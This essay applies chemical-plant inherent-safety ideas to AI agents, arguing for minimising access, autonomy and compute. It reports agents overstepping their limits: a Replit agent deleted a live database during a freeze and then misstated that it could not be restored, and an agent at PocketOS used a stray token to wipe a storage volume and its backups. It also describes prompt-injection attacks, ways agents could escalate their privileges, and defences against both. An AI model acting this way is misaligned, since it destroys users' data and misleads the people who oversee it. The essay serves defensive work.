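In an example with invented scores out of ten, storing MIC gets 3 for preventing a toxic release and 9 for clean water, while making it on demand gets 9 and 5. Somebody who lives beside the plant might give the release a weight of 0.8 and the water 0.2, so storage scores 4.2 and on-demand production scores 8.2. Somebody who fishes far downstream might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which gives storage 7.2 and on-demand production 6.2. The calculation shows that the two people disagree about the weights, but it can't be used to determine whose weights are right.

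The committee also found that neither Bayer nor the earlier owners had systematically assessed inherently safer processes. The companies had identified alternatives that would have reduced the amount of MIC, but rejected them because of cost, product purity and technical limits. Some of those judgements may have been correct, but the committee could not check them fully because a complete analysis of a single alternative typically costs millions of dollars.

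### Does the risk shrink or move?

The main objection to smaller inventories is that they may move the risk elsewhere, because a plant that stores less may need more deliveries. The National Research Council adds that emergency services near a chemical plant are likely to have prepared for a leak, while those along the delivery route probably have fewer resources.

Suppose a plant uses 100 tonnes of a toxic liquid each month. It can take two deliveries of 50 tonnes if it has a large tank, but might need ten deliveries of 10 tonnes if it has a small one. If every delivery has the same small chance of spilling its whole load, the expected amount spilled is the same, but spills on the route become five times as frequent and one-fifth as large with the small tank. The small tank still removes the worst case at the plant, so switching to it is probably worthwhile if large releases do disproportionate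 harm. Switching is less attractive if even a 10-tonne spill would be a disaster for a town on the route.

AI systems can have a similar trade-off. An agent with no standing access to a company's accounts has to request access more often, and somebody can make a mistake each time.

The objection does not always apply. DuPont reduced both storage and transport by making MIC where it used it. Hendershot describes a European company that did something similar with phosgene, a toxic gas. The company had been storing many tons of it between two processes, and replaced that stockpile with a "phosgene machine" that started up on demand and fed the gas straight into the second process. Another company built a plant next door to its ethylene oxide supplier, so that a pipeline could replace both the deliveries and the large tank.

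Substitution can cause a different problem, because the new material may have an unnoticed hazard. Early refrigerators used toxic or flammable substances like ammonia and sulphur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which avoided these dangers but turned out to damage the environment. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, but they need as little as 120 grams. Using a small quantity of this hazardous substance was better than using a larger quantity of CFCs, which had seemed safe.

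The standard reply is to assess a chemical's whole life cycle, counting the hazards of making the ingredients, transporting them, running the plant, using the product and disposing of the waste. In *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, a project sponsored by Britain's safety regulator, Mansfield and Cassidy recommend noting the significant benefits and drawbacks of each alternative at every stage.

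This is good advice, and it would catch many cases in which a company only moves its risk elsewhere. It would not have caught the damage from CFCs in the 1930s, because nobody knew about that damage yet. A change can also reduce the total risk and still be unfair, if it makes things worse for people who live beside the road and never agreed to it.

### Why smaller plants can be cheaper

Kletz claimed that inherently safer plants are often cheaper, even though safety usually costs money. He reasoned that a plant that holds less material needs smaller vessels, which cost less. It also needs less protective equipment, so there is less to buy, test and repair over the decades.

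Leaving out equipment can save money even when the inventory stays the same. Graeme Ellis, a safety consultant, gives the example of a pressure vessel with walls thick enough to contain the highest foreseeable pressure. The thicker steel costs slightly more, but the company may save more than that by not having to install and maintain an automatic pressure cut-out and a relief system.

Carver and colleagues also say that plants designed for low inventories from an early stage are often cheaper. But Kletz acknowledged that much of the progress in shrinking equipment came from the need to reduce costs. Companies tend to build the small plants that save money and abandon the ones that don't, so the plants that exist will make low-inventory design look cheaper than it is.

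Companies may reject smaller equipment even when it would save them a lot of money. Kletz's example was Higee, a compact rotating machine that does the job of a tall distillation column, which separates liquids by their different boiling points. Higee could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but few companies bought one. If distillation accounts for 10 per cent of a project's cost, Higee would save 5 per cent of the total, but it could delay the whole plant if it failed to work properly, so a project manager could sensibly refuse it. Kletz thought that large companies should pay for one or two trial units centrally, because the whole company would benefit from the experience, but many no longer had a central department that could do so.

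Mansfield and Cassidy report that a company may have committed up to 80 per cent of a plant's cost by the time its engineers have drawn the conceptual flowsheet, the first outline of the process. In the companies they studied, many safety reviews began only at the detailed design stage, when engineers could add alarms and valves but it was too late to choose different chemistry.

The cost argument is much weaker for an existing plant. A company building a new plant has to buy a reactor whether it chooses a small or a large one, but a company with an existing plant already owns the large one. Replacing it means paying for a new reactor, losing production during the work, and perhaps persuading customers to accept a slightly different product. The company may still be able to reduce its stocks, as Bayer planned to do, but it will rarely rebuild the process just to make it safer.

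### Rules that require companies to consider alternatives

Governments can make companies at least look for safer designs. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California require reviews for processes that handle certain hazardous substances, according to AIChE. The EPA rejected a similar national requirement in 1996, arguing that companies' safety teams already suggested smaller inventories and safer materials, so a compulsory search would add no benefit.

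The history of Institute makes that argument look too optimistic, as do Mansfield and Cassidy's interviews, in which few people outside specialist safety jobs knew about inherent safety. But a requirement to consider alternatives might not have changed much at Institute, where the owners had considered several and turned them down. Counting completed reviews would therefore be a poor measure of success. A better test would compare how much hazardous material plants hold before and after such a rule, with similar plants elsewhere as a control. Ellis, writing about the oil and gas industry, saw only limited evidence that regulators were using existing European and British requirements to drive improvements.

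The EPA reversed its position in 2024, but companies have until May 2027 to comply, so the federal rule can't have produced much evidence yet. The agency's 2026 proposal to drop the requirement for existing facilities would exempt the plants that already hold large stocks. It would still cover new plants, where a safer design is cheapest.

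## What an AI deployment holds that could be minimised

The owners of the Institute plant could measure their inventory in pounds of methyl isocyanate. An AI deployment has no chemical inventory, so minimisation would have to reduce something else.

The candidates for minimising are what the model can do, its access, its autonomy and its compute. A good candidate would have a unit, so people could check whether they had reduced it. It would cap the harm from any accident, including one nobody had predicted. Once reduced, it would stay low until somebody deliberately changed the design. Access comes closest to meeting these criteria.

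### Capabilities and affordances

People use the word "capability" both for what a model has learned to do and for what its situation allows it to do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, separates the two and uses the term *affordances* for the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings offer it, such as an internet connection.

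A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do if it had whatever affordances it needed. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its *reachable capabilities* also include whatever it could do after using those affordances to get more.

A model stored on a disconnected disk has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual capability to do so until somebody loads it onto a computer. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has a reachable capability to add them, because it can find an online calculator. Giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged.

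*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses the words differently and counts running code and changing permissions as capabilities. It holds that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. With that usage, the claim is almost true by definition, because a system can run code only if somebody lets it. The claim is less obvious for absolute capabilities, since even a highly capable model can't hurt anybody while it is stored on a disconnected disk.

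### One model in three settings

Suppose the shop with the late parcels also wants help with the software that takes its orders. It could use the same model in three ways.

As a chatbot, the model reads code that a programmer pastes in and suggests changes. It has no access to the shop's computers. The worst it can do to the shop is suggest a bad change that the programmer installs without spotting the problem, and then the damage comes through the programmer's access. It might also help a malicious user attack somebody else.

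As a coding agent, the model edits files and runs commands in a test copy of the order system with invented customers. If it deletes every order, the programmer makes a new copy and the shop loses an afternoon of work.

A coding agent with production credentials has the passwords to the live system that customers use. A delete command run there erases real orders, and the backups too if the same password opens them. The agent could also publish customers' addresses, and restoring a backup would not undo that.

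The agent in the test copy and the agent in the live system have the same weights and the same absolute capabilities. They can even issue the same command, and the only difference is the data it acts on.

The test copy protects the shop only if it is separate from the live system. If somebody has filled it with real addresses for convenience, or left a live password in one of its files, the worst outcome is almost as bad as in the live system.

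*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker comparison between two AI systems in a military environment. A malfunction in a system actively used for targeting weapons could be far worse than one in a system that only transliterates archived documents.

### What the model can do

Capability has no natural unit. Researchers can measure how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes, but of two models with the same score, only one may contain the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a less capable system may have learned abilities that a more capable one has not.

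*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AI that would rival or replace people, uses a diagram of three overlapping properties: autonomy (how far a system acts by itself), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). AI is hardest to control where all three are high. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at that one task but does nothing else and does not act by itself. A robotic lawn mower acts by itself but has little generality or intelligence.

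The scheme implies that limiting any one of the three properties would make a system easier to control. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that this is harder than it sounds, because raising one property very far tends to raise the others. In particular, an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

The scheme is useful for thinking about control but is little help in estimating how much damage a system can do. The robotic mower, for example, is easy to control, but its blade can still injure someone. None of the three properties has an agreed unit, and the scheme leaves out access, so an agent with $500 of refund money and an identical agent with $5 million would get the same ratings.

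Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities could let an AI system escape human control, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. They therefore recommend limiting where companies deploy AI systems and what affordances and permissions the systems have, because people can do that today. This is a good practical argument, but a weaker model may still be safer even if nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. Kletz could likewise recommend storing fewer tonnes of a hazardous chemical without knowing how many were safe.

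The developer sets a model's capabilities in training, and most companies that deploy it choose among the models on offer. The whole system can still gain capabilities after the weights are frozen. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks but may become able to when somebody puts the documentation for attack software into its instructions. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further.

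Using a capability does not deplete it. A model that has written one piece of malicious software can write another, whereas a tank that has leaked ten tonnes holds ten tonnes less.

Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as a change in the system's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do, because the capability is still there for a user who gets round the refusal. In process safety terms, a trained refusal is an added-on protection.

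### Access

The shop can measure the agent's access by counting the dollars in the refund account, the customer records the agent can read, and the machines it can change. The shop can't add these together because they have different units, but each has a maximum, and lowering any of them limits the harm an accident can do.

Access is hard to minimise because it can lead to more access. Suppose the coding agent can change the shop's code and nothing else. An automatic program installs any new code on the live system, which stores the password to the refund account. The agent could write code that pays out the refunds, although nobody gave it the password.

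If A is the set of things the agent can use, and U(A) is everything it could unlock with them, the deployer can find the agent's real access by repeating the step

A → A ∪ U(A)

until nothing new appears. In this example, the set starts with only the code and grows to include the live system and then the refund account. The refund account resembles the hot-water tank beside Loy-Lange's steam generators.

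The company that deploys an agent sets its access, but outsiders may find it hard to tell who in the company is responsible. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI developer would govern its own coding agent. The documents named the controls that enforce limits on access, but not who writes the policies behind them. They described someone with the authority to expand a deployment's scope, but no one with the authority to reduce it. Companies may have given someone that authority without disclosing it. If they haven't, access will probably tend to grow.

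Upgrading the model can also enlarge the agent's real access, even if no one changes a permission, because U(A) depends on the model. A stronger agent may find several routes from the code to the refunds that a weaker one would miss. Carlucci and colleagues list a related hazard, in which a company's safeguards do not match the actual capabilities of the model it uses.

Some kinds of access make it especially easy for a system to gain more. For example, Stix and colleagues write that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access.

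### Autonomy and compute

The deployer can measure autonomy by the number of actions or hours between human checks. Compute, counted in operations, has the most exact unit of the four candidates. Training compute is fixed once training ends, while the compute available to run the model limits how fast the deployment can work.

Together, autonomy and running compute determine how much an agent can do before anyone stops it. Suppose the shop's refund agent can pay r refunds an hour of up to v dollars each, t hours pass between checks, and the refund account holds M dollars. The most the shop can lose before a check is

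L = min(M, r × v × t)

which means whichever of the two amounts is smaller. At 40 refunds an hour of up to $50 each, the agent can pay out $2,000 an hour. If a clerk checks only on Fridays, the agent has 168 hours, enough to pay out $336,000. A daily check reduces this to $48,000.

If the account holds only $5,000, the shop can lose at most $5,000 under either schedule, and the agent could pay that out in two and a half hours. Doubling the compute might let the agent pay 80 refunds an hour and empty the account in half the time, but the shop would lose no more money.

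The money in the account therefore limits the possible financial loss, and the agent's speed and the time between checks affect the loss only up to that limit. They matter a great deal if the account is large or if another program tops it up automatically. Slowing the agent or checking it more often does little to prevent a harm that takes a single action, such as deleting a database, unless a person has to approve the action first.

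The deployer sets both autonomy and running compute, but both can increase gradually. A clerk who has approved a thousand of an agent's correct refunds may stop reading them, which raises the agent's real autonomy while its official autonomy stays the same. A cloud service may add computing power automatically when demand increases, and more efficient software can do more work on the same chips.

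### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed similar limits under the name "stunting", which means limiting a system's intellectual abilities or the information it can get, for instance by running it on slow hardware. He argued that a system stunted too little might find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much would be of little use. He separately discussed "boxing", which restricts a system's contact with the outside world and is closer to limiting access.

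Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher, borrowed the engineers' phrase "inherently safe design" in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He mainly meant using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs with no causal connection to the outcome. This is closer to simplifying than to minimising, because an interpretable model that controls a large bank account puts as much money at risk as an opaque one would.

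Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy came closer to minimising in *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They proposed limiting a system's computing power and memory, and capping its performance on certain tasks at a human level.

### Where the energy is

Reducing a chemical inventory works because the inventory contains the energy or poison that does the harm. The American physician William Haddon, who led the federal highway safety agency, built a general theory of injury on the same idea. Runyan and Baker (2009) explain in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* that Haddon held that injuries happen when energy reaches the body in amounts or at rates it cannot withstand. The energy may be kinetic, thermal, chemical or electrical, or it may be ionizing radiation.

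*Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (Haddon, 1973) lists ways to reduce losses caused by energy, beginning with not gathering the energy in the first place. Another is to reduce the amount of energy, and *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* gives the example of building cars with lower top speeds. A car's capability and energy are closely related, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. Halving the top speed therefore cuts the greatest possible kinetic energy by three-quarters, but no such law connects a model's skill to the damage it can do.

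Nancy Leveson, an American pioneer of software safety, has a more basic objection. Software cannot burn or explode, and it does physical harm only through what it controls. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an accident at an English chemical reactor where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Leveson attributes the accident to how the parts interacted rather than to a broken part. The dangerous energy was in the chemicals, so a smaller program would not have reduced it.

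The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is another of her examples. Here too, the dangerous energy was in the beam rather than the software. The machine's designers removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software checks instead. Between 1985 and 1987, several patients received massive overdoses, and the company eventually added hardware safety devices.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's approach to AI. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Dobbe concludes that designers cannot make an AI system safe through technical choices about the model alone.

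However, physical energy is too narrow a measure of what can go wrong. Leveson herself notes that lost or incorrect information can cause financial and scientific losses. Dobbe describes a scandal in the Netherlands in which the authorities, who had used a risk-classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The harm came from the government's power to demand money, which it used partly on the basis of the system's output.

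Leveson's objection is a good reason not to treat a model's skill like a tank of explosive. It also suggests that an agent's access is a better candidate for minimising, because access is the list of things the agent can control. But the Therac-25's software, one of her older examples, could not look for a second machine to operate, whereas a capable agent may find passwords or connections that nobody meant to give it. An agent's skill therefore affects how much it can control.

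### Watt's low-pressure engine

Leveson also compared software with steam engines, and her conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on limits. In a 1994 article, which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted, she describes how James Watt kept his engines at 5 to 15 psi and opposed higher pressures because the engines might explode. Soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines that were more powerful and economical.

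Frequent explosions followed. Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler got too hot, but the number of explosions kept rising. The engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and operators had economic reasons to override the devices. In the United States, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

Watt's limit on pressure looks like a strong case for inherent safety, because it reduced the danger without anyone needing to understand boilers. The valves and plugs failed partly because nobody did. But Watt only delayed high-pressure steam in Britain. Leveson thinks it more practical to limit risk through simple, safe designs than to limit how people use a technology. She praises a Canadian reactor-shutdown program of only about 6,000 lines of code and contrasts it with a British one of 100,000 lines.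 Kletz would have called the smaller program an example of simplifying.

Her argument is more persuasive for a whole industry than for a single deployment. Watt could not stop his competitors from raising steam pressure, but a shop can put less money in its agent's account without its competitors' agreement. The history suggests that limits are unlikely to last if they make a technology much less useful, but a shop gives up little by removing access its agent does not need for its job.

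### What behaves like an inventory

*Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists Haddon's strategies, which separate the amount of a hazard from the rate at which it escapes. An agent's access is an amount, because the money, records and machines it can reach limit what it can directly lose, leak or break, provided that the deployer has counted everything the agent could unlock.

Access is less like an inventory when only a setting limits it. A rule against spending more than $5,000 from a large account resembles the big tank that staff keep half empty. A separate account that holds only $5,000 is closer to a small tank, although somebody can still top it up. Data that the shop doesn't keep fits Kletz's slogan best. If the shop deletes addresses after the parcels arrive, no agent can leak them from the shop's records, whatever permissions the agent has.

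Running compute is more like the width of a pipe, and autonomy is more like the time before somebody closes the valve. Limiting them reduces the harm from an accident that unfolds gradually, provided that somebody is ready to intervene. Limiting training compute does not even limit the rate of harm, because training compute does not directly determine how fast the finished model runs or what it can access.

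A model's capability is usually more like a property of a chemical, such as how readily it reacts, than the quantity in the tank, so choosing a weaker model is a kind of substitution. Dangerous knowledge is a partial exception because it can itself escape, as when a chatbot explains how to make a poison. Restricting the chatbot's access to other computers does not prevent this. A model cannot pass on a recipe that it never learned and cannot work out, unless somebody puts the recipe in its instructions or gives it a way to look it up.

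## Limiting an agent's access and autonomy

Computer security has its own version of Kletz's advice. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a rule security engineers call *least privilege*. They also wrote that a program should have no access until someone grants it. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), coding agents routinely do the opposite, because once installed they can use whatever files, passwords and network connections are open to the person running them.

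Least privilege is a way of minimising access, and the hard part is working out in advance what a job needs.

### Cutting down one agent's access

Suppose the shop's owner sets up the late-parcels agent with their own login. That login gives the agent access to 40,000 customer records, the website, the payroll and a bank account holding $60,000. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can do before somebody else has to make a decision. With the owner's login, the agent's maximum completed effect is roughly the loss of the business.

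The owner first gives the agent its own login, which can access only the orders and a separate refund account holding $5,000. The worst case then no longer includes the website, the payroll or the other $55,000.

The owner then makes the agent's access to the orders read-only. The agent can no longer delete or falsify an order, but it can still leak 40,000 addresses. OpenAI notes that nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission to use it on a particular object. If the order system enforces the second kind and opens only the order that the customer's email is about, a hijacked agent leaks one address at a time.

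The $50 limit on each refund and the balance, which caps the total, don't control who receives the money. If the payment service refunds only the card that paid, a thief who hijacks the agent can't collect the refunds, although the shop could still lose $5,000 to customers who didn't deserve them. OpenAI recommends enforcing limits like these as close as possible to the effect, which here means in the payment service rather than in the agent's instructions.

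A purchase can fall within an agent's spending limits and still be unauthorized. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing would mean signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

The agent's credentials should also expire. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. A thief who finds a credential that lasts a year may have months to use it, but a credential that lasts fifteen minutes will probably expire before anyone finds it. Expiry does not limit the harm the agent can do while its credential is valid. Stopping the agent may not cancel its credentials, so the owner needs a way to do both.

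For a job that changes many records at once, such as merging duplicate customers, the agent can work on a copy, as the coding agent does in the test system. The owner checks the result before applying it to the real records.

This leaves a few actions that the job requires and that are hard to reverse, such as refunding $400 for a lost bicycle. A clerk can approve each one.

### Missing permissions and refused requests

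Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give a good test for telling inherent limits from added-on ones. An inherent limit determines whether an agent can attempt an action at all, whereas a guardrail checks the action once the agent has attempted it. In their example, an agent summarises an email. If it has no tool for sending, forwarding or deleting mail, a hostile instruction in the email can't make it do any of those things. If it has those tools, the defence depends on the model refusing.

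By this test, the separate login, read-only access and small balance are inherent limits. The clerk's approval and any program that watches for suspicious refunds are added safeguards, because the agent can still make the request and something has to stop it.

The division is less clean than it is in a chemical plant. Withholding a permission works only because a server checks the agent's credentials and refuses the request, and a server can have faults. An engineer might therefore class it as a guard, like the metal deck around a mower blade, and call a limit "inherent" only when the money isn't in the account or the shop never kept the records. Still, a permission check is much more dependable than a monitor that uses judgement, because it applies a fixed rule regardless of how an email is worded.

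Iyer and Suresh Babu's method is a borderline case of inherently safer design. It hides a dangerous tool until there is trusted evidence that the user has authorised its use, for example by confirming the recipient of an email. In their tests, planted instructions could not trigger the hidden tools, but the defence failed when the researchers let the planted text forge the evidence. The system always included the ability to send email, and a program controlled when the agent could use it, so the method resembles a large tank that staff keep half empty.

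### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

The freeze was a procedural measure, since it evidently left the agent able to change the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development databases from live ones. This is a better fix than a firmer instruction, because an agent working on the development database can't delete the live one by mistake.

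The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. The company was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for what the founder, Jer Crane, called a routine task. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, apparently assuming that the volume belonged only to the test environment. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command. It also erased the backups, which were on the same volume. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

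The agent had used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. In a post quoted by The Daily WTF, Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. Staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records and calendars. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the cloud provider Railway later reported that the company had recovered the database with all the customer's data.

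The agent was assigned a narrow job, but it could use any token it found. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

Several ordinary limits would have helped PocketOS. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. A short-lived token would probably have expired before the agent found it. None of these measures depends on a more careful model. A human monitor would have had nine seconds to intervene. Carlucci and colleagues question whether the 30-minute monitoring delay in their reconstruction of a typical developer is short enough, given how fast agents act.

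Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could recover them, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect at once. Railway (2026) now applies the 48-hour delay to both. The agent can still delete the volume, but the owner can undo it during that time. In inherently safer design, this is called moderating, because the same act does less harm. It also adds very little work for customers, because nobody has to approve deletions.

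### Meta's Rule of Two

Both databases were lost through mistakes, but an attacker can also turn an agent against its user. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the premise that developers cannot yet reliably detect these instructions. It therefore allows an agent at most two of the following properties in one session:

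- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message telling it to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it somewhere with no private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

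Warehouses follow the same logic when they store reactive chemicals separately. At Bhopal, methyl isocyanate stayed in its tank until water got in. Separation makes a dangerous combination less likely but doesn't reduce the amount of either chemical. Similarly, the email assistant that can't write to strangers still has access to the whole inbox. Also limiting its access, for example to the last month's mail, reduces the harm if the separation fails. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

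Moving two drums apart makes them as safe as before, but a model that has read a hostile message keeps it in its working text. Meta therefore applies the rule to a whole session and treats a new session as a fresh start because its working text is empty. It also allows some one-way changes, such as letting an agent browse the web and then removing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Restoring that ability afterwards would complete the attacker's path. Saved notes can contaminate even a new session, and OpenAI warns that harmful text in an agent's memory can persist from one task to the next.

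The rule would probably not have saved either database. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that hostile text played a part, and the rule allows an agent that reads only trusted material to both reach sensitive systems and change them. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Experiments on restricting permissions

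In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested permissions that fit one task and change as the task develops. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of the actions the agent may take, with limits such as "send messages only to Alice". An ordinary program checks each action against the list and blocks any that the list does not allow. The language model can propose a new list when the agent learns something, and a logic solver checks whether the new list would permit anything the old one did not. The system applies a narrower list automatically, while a broader one needs approval.

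The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which the data contains planted instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent. On a second set of tests, ASB, it fell from 70.3 per cent to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

These figures come from runs that automatically approved every request for broader permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the lists instead, no attack in the AgentDojo comparison succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

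The experiment also shows why permissions need to be specific. A simpler defence, which asked a model to choose the tools for each task and removed the rest, let more attacks through and prevented more legitimate work. It could not allow emails to Alice while blocking emails to the attacker, because it could only keep or remove the whole email tool.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of Progent, using hand-written permissions, with a rival system. No attack succeeded against either, and under attack they completed similar shares of the legitimate tasks, roughly 60 per cent in banking and 87 to 89 per cent in office work.

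Strict permissions can still block useful work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of permitted actions on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 combinations of task and attack for each condition. Without an attack, task completion fell from 100 to 80 per cent, entirely because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The shop would have the same problem with any customer who asks for a refund to a different card.

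The list also did not measurably improve safety on that test, because the two 2026 models resisted every attack without it. But they attempted some of the attacker's actions, and the list blocked seven of them.

Added-on guards vary much more. *CT0* (2026) tested several on an agent that, without a guard, completed 23 of 32 legitimate tasks and failed to resist 16 of 64 attacks. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but cut completed tasks to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2 and lost only one task. A filter for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 18 of 64 tasks under attack, less than half of the 42 it completed without a guard. A company that compared only the number of successful attacks would choose the filter.

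It is unclear how much danger prompt injection still poses to the best models. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each model in each setting, and in one setting more than 90 per cent succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time against its latest models with no extra safeguards, and 19 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of tests used different attacks and tools, so their results do not show a trend. I would not expect a company to know which tests resemble its own deployment, so it has reason to limit a model's access even if the model scores well.

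Agents also tend to use more access than they need when it is available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. Trusting an agent to pick the weaker tool is therefore a poor substitute for removing the powerful one.

### When approval becomes a habit

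Anthropic has tested whether people stop reading the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. By itself, that figure is weak evidence that people stop reading, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

In a more informative experiment that Anthropic also reports, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

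Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and people might do better when their own data is at stake. But the stakes were the same throughout a session, so they don't easily explain why the testers got worse by the end.

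The automated check is an added-on protection too. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

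The evidence against constant approvals is strong, but there is less evidence about rare ones. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands. However, they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Limiting access makes approvals more useful by reducing their number. If the shop's agent can refund at most $50, and only to the original card, the clerk can let those refunds through and carefully review the few larger ones. In the Progent experiment, only 6 per cent of the changes to the agent's permissions needed approval. OpenAI says the reviewer should see the proposed effect, what it will change and where any data will go. The clerk can more easily refuse "Refund $400 to a card that has never bought anything here" than "Use payment tool?"

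### Written rules and commercial pressure

Least privilege is now standard official advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to apply it to each agent's tools, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells companies not to let agents use administrator privileges. OpenAI has shipped its coding agent, Codex, with network access off by default and permission to edit only the current project.

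Companies also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue computing power, data or credentials as goals of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to stay within what people have authorised and not to seek power in unauthorised ways. These rules could help in a case like PocketOS, where a model that stopped and asked about the token would have done no harm. But they are added protections, like trained refusals, and do not reduce the worst harm a model could do.

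Company-wide policies are often vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Most of the companies described research they hoped to do rather than limits they would apply.

Customers want agents that can do more with fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the check submit about 25 per cent more code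 changes, although the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first.

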